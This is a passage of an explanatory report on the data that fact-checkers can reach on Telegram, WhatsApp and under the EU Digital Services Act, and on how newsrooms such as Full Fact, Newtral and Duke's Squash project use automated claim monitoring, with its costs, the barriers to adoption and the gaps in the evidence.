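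Telegram is the most open of the four to software. An ordinary account can read the full history of any public channel through a free API. However, many channels are hard to find unless somebody shares a link, so it is difficult to know which ones to read. Central European fact-checkers often met Telegram content only as screenshots on Facebook, after it had moved to a larger audience. Telegram has also had little contact with fact-checkers. Maldita.es' *1st Policy Survey of European Fact-checking Organisations* covered 24 organisations in about 2021. Of those that had met large platforms to discuss policy, 93% had talked to Facebook and 37% to Twitter (now X), but none had talked to Telegram.

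### Private chats and tip lines

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. WhatsApp's computers pass on the scrambled version, so neither the company nor a fact-checker with full access to those computers could read it. Outsiders can search only WhatsApp's Channels, which work like public news feeds. The Meta Content Library includes active channels that are verified or have at least 100 followers.

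Telegram groups are not end-to-end encrypted, but private ones are still open only to people who have an invitation. A fact-checker can join such a group, or a WhatsApp group whose link somebody has posted online, and read what members write, but she has to decide whether to hide who she is and will see only the groups she has found. Hrckova and colleagues list legal, technical and staffing reasons why nobody has automated the monitoring of messaging apps, and call tips from users the only relevant source.

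A tip line is a phone number or chat account to which people forward suspicious messages. People forwarding a message can already read it, so they can share it without breaking its encryption. Software can then transcribe voice messages, group copies of the same rumour and match them to published fact-checks, as it does with public posts.

Tip lines can work well for popular rumours. *Tiplines to Uncover Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tip line during India's 2019 election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tip line covered the most popular content well, and received most of that content before it appeared in the public groups. The researchers could not compare the tip line with small family groups, because they could not see the messages in them.

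The rumours a tip line misses depend on who uses it. People forward messages they doubt, so a rumour that everybody in a group believes may never arrive. Suppose 2,000 people see a false message about a polling station. If 5% of them know about the tip line and one in 50 of those reports the message, the team gets two tips. If the same message circulates among people who distrust fact-checkers, the team gets none. The number of tips is therefore a poor measure of how far a rumour has spread, although it is often the only one available. An organised group can also distort it by sending the same message hundreds of times.

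The main burden is staff time. If 300 messages arrive in a day and each takes two minutes to read and answer, the work takes ten hours. Software that correctly answers half of them from the archive would cut this to five hours, still most of one person's day. Some fact-checking organisations in Latin America use open-source software to collect and answer requests on WhatsApp, but none of the Central European fact-checkers mentioned using it, and they found this kind of communication too cumbersome. Slow replies can also cost money. Under WhatsApp's 2025 pricing, an organisation can reply for free within 24 hours of a person's last message, but usually has to pay to write to them after that. A new check often takes longer than a day, so the team pays most often for claims it had to investigate from scratch.

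### What the law allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, could make much of the public material accessible. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. Telegram reported 41 million in 2024, just below the threshold.

Article 40 of the act gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. Researchers at recognised research organisations can ask a national regulator to obtain data that a platform does not publish, such as how often its software recommended a post. Fact-checkers without the backing of a research institute will rarely qualify. The other kind is open to researchers at non-profit bodies and covers data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where technically possible. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose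 who funds the work and keep the data secure.

Non-profit fact-checkers can use the second kind, but only for research into what the act calls systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. A project to measure how a false claim about postal voting spread through five countries should qualify. It is much less clear whether a team can use the data every morning to choose which claims to check, because a platform could call that journalism instead of research. Commercial newsrooms do not fit the conditions well, and the act does not help a Kenyan team that monitors Kenyan posts.

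Fact-checkers wanted this access before the law existed. All the organisations that answered Maldita.es rated data access for fact-checkers, researchers and civil society as an effective measure against disinformation. But only half had reviewed the draft act, and under 20% had tried to influence it. At that time the draft gave access only to academics, and lawmakers later added non-profit bodies.

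The European Commission has begun to enforce the rules. In August 2024 it asked Meta how researchers could access the Content Library and what they could do there, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. One of its objections was that X's terms prevented eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from the website without using the API).

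Most large platforms ban scraping in their terms. Browsing agents make scraping technically easier, but much of Facebook, Instagram and X is visible only to people who have logged in, and a platform can close accounts that behave like machines or sue the people scraping. Since November 2024, X's terms have included a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that somebody accesses beyond a limit of one million a day. Platforms can lose in court. In January 2024 an American judge ruled against Meta in a case about a company that had collected public pages without logging in. Even if it expected to win, a five-person team may decide that it can't afford the legal fees.

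Data protection law applies even when a platform cooperates. European rules give extra protection to information about people's health and political opinions, and a database of who posted what about vaccines and elections contains a lot of both. The rules require each country to make exceptions for journalism, but countries have written these exceptions differently, so a system that is lawful in one may need changes in another. Tip lines also hold phone numbers and private messages, some about people who don't know the messages were forwarded.

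The simplest protection is to delete whatever the software does not flag, but then the team has no unflagged sentences to read when it tests the detector. One compromise is to keep a small random sample of them for a week, with the names of private individuals removed, and delete the rest immediately.

### Other organisations' fact-checks

A monitoring system also needs to reach published fact-checks, or it will have nothing to match new claims to. ClaimReview, the profession's shared format, is a short piece of code that a fact-checker adds to an article to identify the claim, the person who made it and the verdict in a form that software can read. According to Poynter (2025), more than 250,000 fact-checks have this code.

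In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview information in its search results. Searchers had been able to see the claim and the verdict next to a link. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* describes the new results as generic, with no verdict. Google called the change a minor clean-up with no effect on traffic to the pages. Fact-checkers said Google had not warned or consulted them.

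Google's end of support for ClaimReview matters less for monitoring than it may seem. Google still runs Fact Check Explorer, its search engine for published checks, and beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* quotes an assurance that it will continue. Software can get the same results through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*. ClaimReview is an open standard, so anyone can build another search engine on it.

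Fewer fact-checkers may add the code, because filling in the fields takes time and appearing in search results was one of the main rewards. One organisation in the study by Hrckova and colleagues tried it on fifteen claims and concluded that it would need software to fill in the fields. At some large media companies, fact-checkers cannot edit the shared website at all. Ryan counted about 40,500 articles with ClaimReview code in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Google's announcement cannot have caused this fall, which came before it. Teams may simply have published fewer checks.

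Language models offer a way around the problem because they can extract the claim, the speaker and the verdict from an ordinary article. This requires permission, or at least no technical block. In the International Fact-Checking Network's 2026 survey, 62.8% of organisations did not stop AI companies' crawlers from copying their sites, 14.6% did, and 22.6% were not sure. Almost a quarter required permission or payment for reusing their work. Fact-checkers could settle this among themselves, for example by letting accredited organisations copy each other's archives for matching.

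### Which obstacles could someone remove?

Encryption is the hardest barrier to change. A system that let fact-checkers read private messages would also let governments and criminals read them, and the people who run tip lines in repressive countries would be among the first to suffer. WhatsApp could instead let each phone compare forwarded messages with a downloaded list of checked claims. That would warn the reader without exposing the message, but it would not help fact-checkers find new rumours.

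The cost of processing video is also a technical obstacle, but it is shrinking as transcription gets cheaper. Most of the other obstacles result from decisions by platforms and lawmakers. Meta gave journalists CrowdTangle for years, so it could admit commercial newsrooms to the Content Library and let approved fact-checkers export posts from smaller pages. X could charge fact-checkers less, TikTok could remove the delay and accept applicants from Africa and Latin America, and Google could restore the verdicts to its search results. European lawmakers could state that choosing claims to check counts as research under the Digital Services Act, whether or not the organisation makes a profit.

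Platforms have some reason to be cautious about giving access to their data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, a political consultancy was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app that used Facebook's API. The scandal is a good argument for protecting people with few followers, but a weak one for restricting access to a minister's public page. Platforms also have less respectable reasons. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Meta cut off journalists after many of them had used CrowdTangle for unflattering stories about the company.

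## What has happened where newsrooms use automated monitoring?

Some newsrooms use automated monitoring every day, and it lets small teams cover much more of the media than they could without it. There is fair evidence that it saves time, though most of that evidence comes from the people who make or run the software. Nobody seems to have measured how many important claims these systems miss.

Few such systems exist. Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024), in *Fact-Checking Automation*, spent a year studying the software at Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, and interviewed five people involved in the two projects. They found only five organisations that continuously used automation to check political speech: Full Fact, Chequeado, Africa Check, Newtral and the Duke lab. Even that overstates the number of separate systems in regular use, because the first three organisations share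 technology and the Duke lab had only run pilots.

| System | What it monitors | What people still do | Main figure, and who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact AI (Britain) | News sites, television, radio, podcasts, social media | Choose, check and write | A third of a million sentences a weekday (the maker) |
| ClaimHunter and transcription tools (Newtral, Spain) | Chosen X accounts, television, radio, podcasts, YouTube | Choose, check and write | None |
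| Sorting system (Maldita.es, Spain) | WhatsApp messages from the public | Choose, check and write | None |
| Chequeabot (Chequeado, Argentina) | Audio, video, several social networks | Check and write | Half of 2020's checks of leaders' statements began with it (the maker) |
| Storyboard (Norway) | Social media | Search, choose, check and write | None |
| Squash (Duke, United States) | Live debates | Approve each match | None |

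### Full Fact AI in Britain

Larraz and colleagues report that before 2019 Full Fact found about 100 claims a day that it could check, and that its software now goes through about 100,000. The two figures are not really comparable, because people had picked out the original 100 as checkable, while the 100,000 are everything the software labels as a claim. According to Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, Full Fact's tools discard more than 99% of the items and leave several dozen, from which the staff choose. The staff write at most ten full checks a day, so the software gives them a wider choice but does not let them publish a thousand times as much.

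At first, few of Full Fact's own checks seem to have come from the software. In late 2021, one of its data scientists told Procter and colleagues about a tool that indexed the previous 24 hours of British media. It dropped sports results, celebrity gossip and marriage announcements, grouped the remaining claims by topic, and put the stories that most newspapers had covered at the top. A fact-checker could read the list in about five minutes each morning. The data scientist thought the team had published two or three checks in the previous few months from claims found this way. If the team published five checks a day, three in three months would be about 1% of its output.

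That figure is low partly because of how the tool ranked stories. A British fact-checker who has read the morning papers already knows what most of them are covering. The software is probably more useful for material that nobody has time to sit through. In one example from Full Fact, the tool found the passage containing vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast. In another, it found several members of parliament repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, so Full Fact could ask them to correct it. Full Fact makes the tool and chose these successes, but software has an obvious advantage at this kind of task.

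The same data scientist had refused to write a program that predicted which claims were worth checking, because a fact-checker told him that each choice took hours of debate. By 2025 Full Fact had moved some way towards such a program. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, describes a harm score that users can switch on. It applies Cunliffe-Jones's model of harm, which depends partly on how wrong a claim is. The software has to estimate that part before anyone has checked the claim. The fact-checkers still decide what to investigate, but they are less likely to notice a claim with a low score.

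### Full Fact's users in Africa and the Arab world

Outside Britain, 45 organisations in 26 countries used the software in 2024, in three languages. Full Fact describes how a coalition of Ghanaian fact-checkers used it during that year's election. Full Fact trained 25 of the fact-checkers, and the software monitored ten local radio stations. One false claim was that more than five million students had benefited from free secondary schooling, and in two weeks the software found it repeated 12 times on radio, YouTube and Twitter. But the coalition worked with over 100 media houses in 45 Ghanaian languages, so the software probably covered little of what people heard in their own languages.

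In South Africa, Africa Check used the software to transcribe speeches at four parties' manifesto launches. Its deputy chief editor said this greatly reduced the time staff spent listening and writing down claims. She was praising the transcription, the least specialised part of the system, which many general-purpose tools now do well.

Africa Check's published work also seems to have depended more on the software than Full Fact's did. In Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*, Full Fact's head of AI said that Full Fact's models had identified 25% of the checks Africa Check published. That is below Chequeado's figure of half, but far above the two or three checks at Full Fact. Africa Check may have relied on the software more because it covers several large countries, while Full Fact's staff had a thorough manual routine and could read their national press in a morning. The three figures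 count different things, and none of them shows whether staff would have found the same claims without the software.

The best evidence of time saved comes from the Arab world. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network tried an Arabic version of the software, and 15 completed surveys before and after using it. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), 13 of the 15 said it significantly sped up their work, and 13 could monitor more outlets. Twelve could check speeches live, seven of them for the first time. Five made it their main tool for monitoring and finding claims.

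Full Fact also reports that only one organisation had spent less than an hour a day on monitoring before using the software, while eight could extract claims in under an hour afterwards. The two answers may not be comparable, since monitoring a day's media involves more than extracting claims from an interview. The surveys also relied on organisations' own estimates of the time saved, not measured hours, and at least ten users did not complete them. Teams that had stopped using the software were probably less likely to answer. Still, seven organisations reported that they had begun live checking, and they are unlikely to be mistaken about that.

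The effect on output was modest. Users at the 25 organisations published more than 145 checks with the software's help over four months, or about six per organisation. Full Fact does not say how many they would have published without it.

### What it costs

The software was too expensive for a newsroom of ordinary size to build alone. Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant* reports that the work began with a $2 million Google grant, shared by four organisations over three years. In 2024 a fund supported by Google gave Full Fact another £443,482 for the software, according to Tobitt's *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*. If that year's 45 users had split this sum equally, each would have paid about £9,900. Over a third of accredited fact-checkers have annual budgets of $100,000 or less, so this would have taken more than a tenth of their budget.

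Full Fact now sells licences for its software, but it built up its user base largely with Google's money. Google supplied more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income in 2024, then cut or let lapse all of this support. Full Fact still received £205,978 for the software from the same fund in 2025, less than half the previous year's amount. Press Gazette reports that it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of the total, at the end of that year.

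The Arab organisations lost access altogether. Rawan Damen, who heads the group that runs their network, said fact-checkers had gone back to slow manual work. A five-person team that has stopped practising the manual routine, or has cut the hours for it, could be worse off after losing the software than if it had never had it. Full Fact offered newsrooms in the United States subsidised licences and short training sessions before the 2026 midterm elections.

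### Spain, Portugal and Norway

Spanish fact-checkers have gone further in replacing human listening with software. For *AI and Automation's Role in Iberian Fact-checking Agencies* (2024), Gonçalves, Torre and colleagues interviewed one person each at Newtral, Maldita.es and Verificat in Spain and Polígrafo in Portugal between November 2022 and January 2023.

Newtral's ClaimHunter follows selected accounts on X and highlights sentences that may need checking. Other tools transcribe television, radio, podcasts and YouTube videos. Rubén Míguez, who runs the department that develops these tools, said fact-checkers no longer spent time listening to television or podcasts for false claims and could follow far more politicians than before. Many of their decisions now start with what the system highlights.

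This is close to the autonomation that Hrckova and colleagues proposed. It saves more time than Full Fact's arrangement, where staff also monitor manually, but it removes the people most likely to notice a claim the software missed.

Maldita.es applies similar software to messages from the public. Its system groups WhatsApp requests about the same content, transcribes recordings and highlights what staff could check. Pablo Hernández, who coordinates its academic research, said the groupings help the newsroom judge which topics are urgent. He and Míguez considered their WhatsApp chatbots essential during the pandemic, when requests surged.

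The other two interviewees saw less change. Alba Tobella of Verificat said daily work was much faster but that training the machine took a lot of time. Gustavo Sampaio of Polígrafo valued the speed but worried that fact-checkers might stick to what the algorithm presents. Newtral and Verificat both use ClaimHunter, so the software alone cannot explain why Míguez described a dramatic change and Tobella did not. Their jobs may have mattered, since he is an engineer who builds such tools and she is a journalist in charge of content.

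Gonçalves and colleagues also quote an unnamed newsroom that said in a 2023 survey of news organisations that it had saved more than 80% in monitoring and searching for checkable phrases. The newsroom does not explain in the quotation how it measured the saving.

The only evidence on Norway's Storyboard is a user's opinion. In one of the four composite portraits by Dierickx and colleagues, the manager of a small team prefers Storyboard to CrowdTangle because it returns less irrelevant material and is better at finding problematic content. At least one interviewee presumably held that view, but the portrait includes no numbers. It does show that a team may judge a monitoring tool mainly by how much irrelevant material its members have to read.

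### Squash, which stayed in the pilot stage

The Duke Reporters' Lab designed its system, Squash, for the public rather than for fact-checkers. Squash sent live debate audio to Google's transcription service, used ClaimBuster to pick out checkable sentences, and searched a database of published checks for a match. After a journalist approved the match, a summary of the old check appeared on viewers' screens within seconds.

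Larraz and colleagues describe four obstacles that kept it experimental:

- the transcripts contained errors;
- the software often chose the wrong check, because a shared word or number could outweigh the subject of the sentence;
- too few published checks existed to match most claims, especially outside national politics; and
- a small difference in wording, or the passage of time, could make an old verdict wrong for a new statement.

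In the housing example, Squash might have shown the verdict on the minister's false claim in response to the true claim about mortgages. Because of such mismatches, the lab began labelling matches as "related" checks, which is more accurate but leaves viewers to work out whether the politician has just said something false. It also built a tool called Gardener, which let a journalist choose from three possible matches, though this was slower.

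Even correct matches caused problems on screen. The summary appeared a few seconds after the claim, so viewers could not always tell which statement it referred to, and politicians made new claims while people were still reading it. Viewers might also assume that any claim without a summary was true.

Current speech recognition and language models would make the first two problems much smaller, but they cannot match a claim to a check that nobody has written. A model that checked new claims itself during a debate would not need an archive, but it would publish its own verdicts, which fact-checkers are unwilling to allow. Squash's record is weak evidence against automated monitoring for internal use, because fact-checkers can dismiss bad matches in private, as they do with Full Fact's software.

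### Why many tools go unused

Many fact-checkers have never heard of most tools. The Nordic researchers listed 133 in 2022, and a Swedish interviewee told Dierickx and colleagues about receiving a survey that named many tools, none of which the interviewee recognized.

Learning a new tool also takes time that small teams lack. Kate Wilkinson, who manages Full Fact's software, told Larraz and colleagues that it was hard to persuade people with daily deadlines to adopt something that would slow them down at first. If a tool took 20 hours to learn and then saved half an hour a day, a team that monitors the news daily would recover the time after 40 working days, which would make the tool worth learning. But the team in another of the Nordic portraits publishes about 20 checks a year and already has a routine that works, so it has little reason to try one.

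Price matters most to newsrooms with little money. Four of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed raised it, two of them Polish, one Nigerian and one Indian. The Nordic interviewees did not mind paying for a subscription if the tool met their needs, though the manager who liked Storyboard found Meltwater, a commercial media-monitoring service, much more expensive than CrowdTangle.

Fact-checkers also reject tools that do not suit their material. David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told Larraz and colleagues that an algorithm might be 90% accurate on election campaign speeches and still be useless on random Facebook pages. Full Fact tested outside tools, found them less accurate than advertised, and built its own. Chris Guess, the Duke lab's chief technology officer, complained that people who build models often have no idea how journalists work. Fact-checkers working in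 languages other than English told Warren and colleagues that many tools were less reliable for them, and the Nigerian journalist said most could not understand African accents. Speech recognition has improved since those 2024 interviews, but each newsroom would have to test it on its own broadcasts.

Researchers often name opacity as another reason, and the Nordic interviewees insisted that they had to trust a tool before using it. Opacity is a weaker objection to automated monitoring than to automated verdicts, because fact-checkers can see for themselves whether a suggested claim is worth checking.

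The way platforms pay fact-checkers may discourage adoption too. Larraz and colleagues argue that Meta's programme drew attention away from political speech and reduced interest in software for checking it. Meta pays participating teams to check viral posts and sends them a queue of these posts, so they earn nothing extra by monitoring parliament.

### What nobody has measured

Larraz and colleagues found few quantitative measures of how these systems affect daily work. The Arab surveys come closest to a before-and-after test, but they had no comparison group and did not cover what the software missed. None of the other studies compared a team using automated monitoring with a similar team monitoring by hand.

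A newsroom could estimate its misses fairly cheaply. For a week, one person monitors a set of programmes by hand without seeing the software's suggestions, and the editors then judge both lists together without knowing which claims came from where. Suppose they accept 20 of the person's claims and 30 of the software's, and 15 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, then

estimated total = (20 × 30) ÷ 15 = 40

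The software found 30 of an estimated 40 claims worth checking, and the person found 20. Together they found 35, leaving about five that neither found. The two searches would not be fully independent, because both would easily notice a startling claim by a prime minister and easily miss a quiet one on local radio. The true total would therefore probably be higher than 40, and the software's share lower than three-quarters.

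To find out whether the software improves the work, researchers would need to give it to some teams and not others, perhaps by staggering the dates on which they get access. They could then compare how many checks each team published, how soon after the claim, and how harmful editors thought the claims were. The Arab network offered two opportunities to do this, when its members gained the software and when they lost it. Their published archives may still be good enough to compare the months before, during and after they had access.
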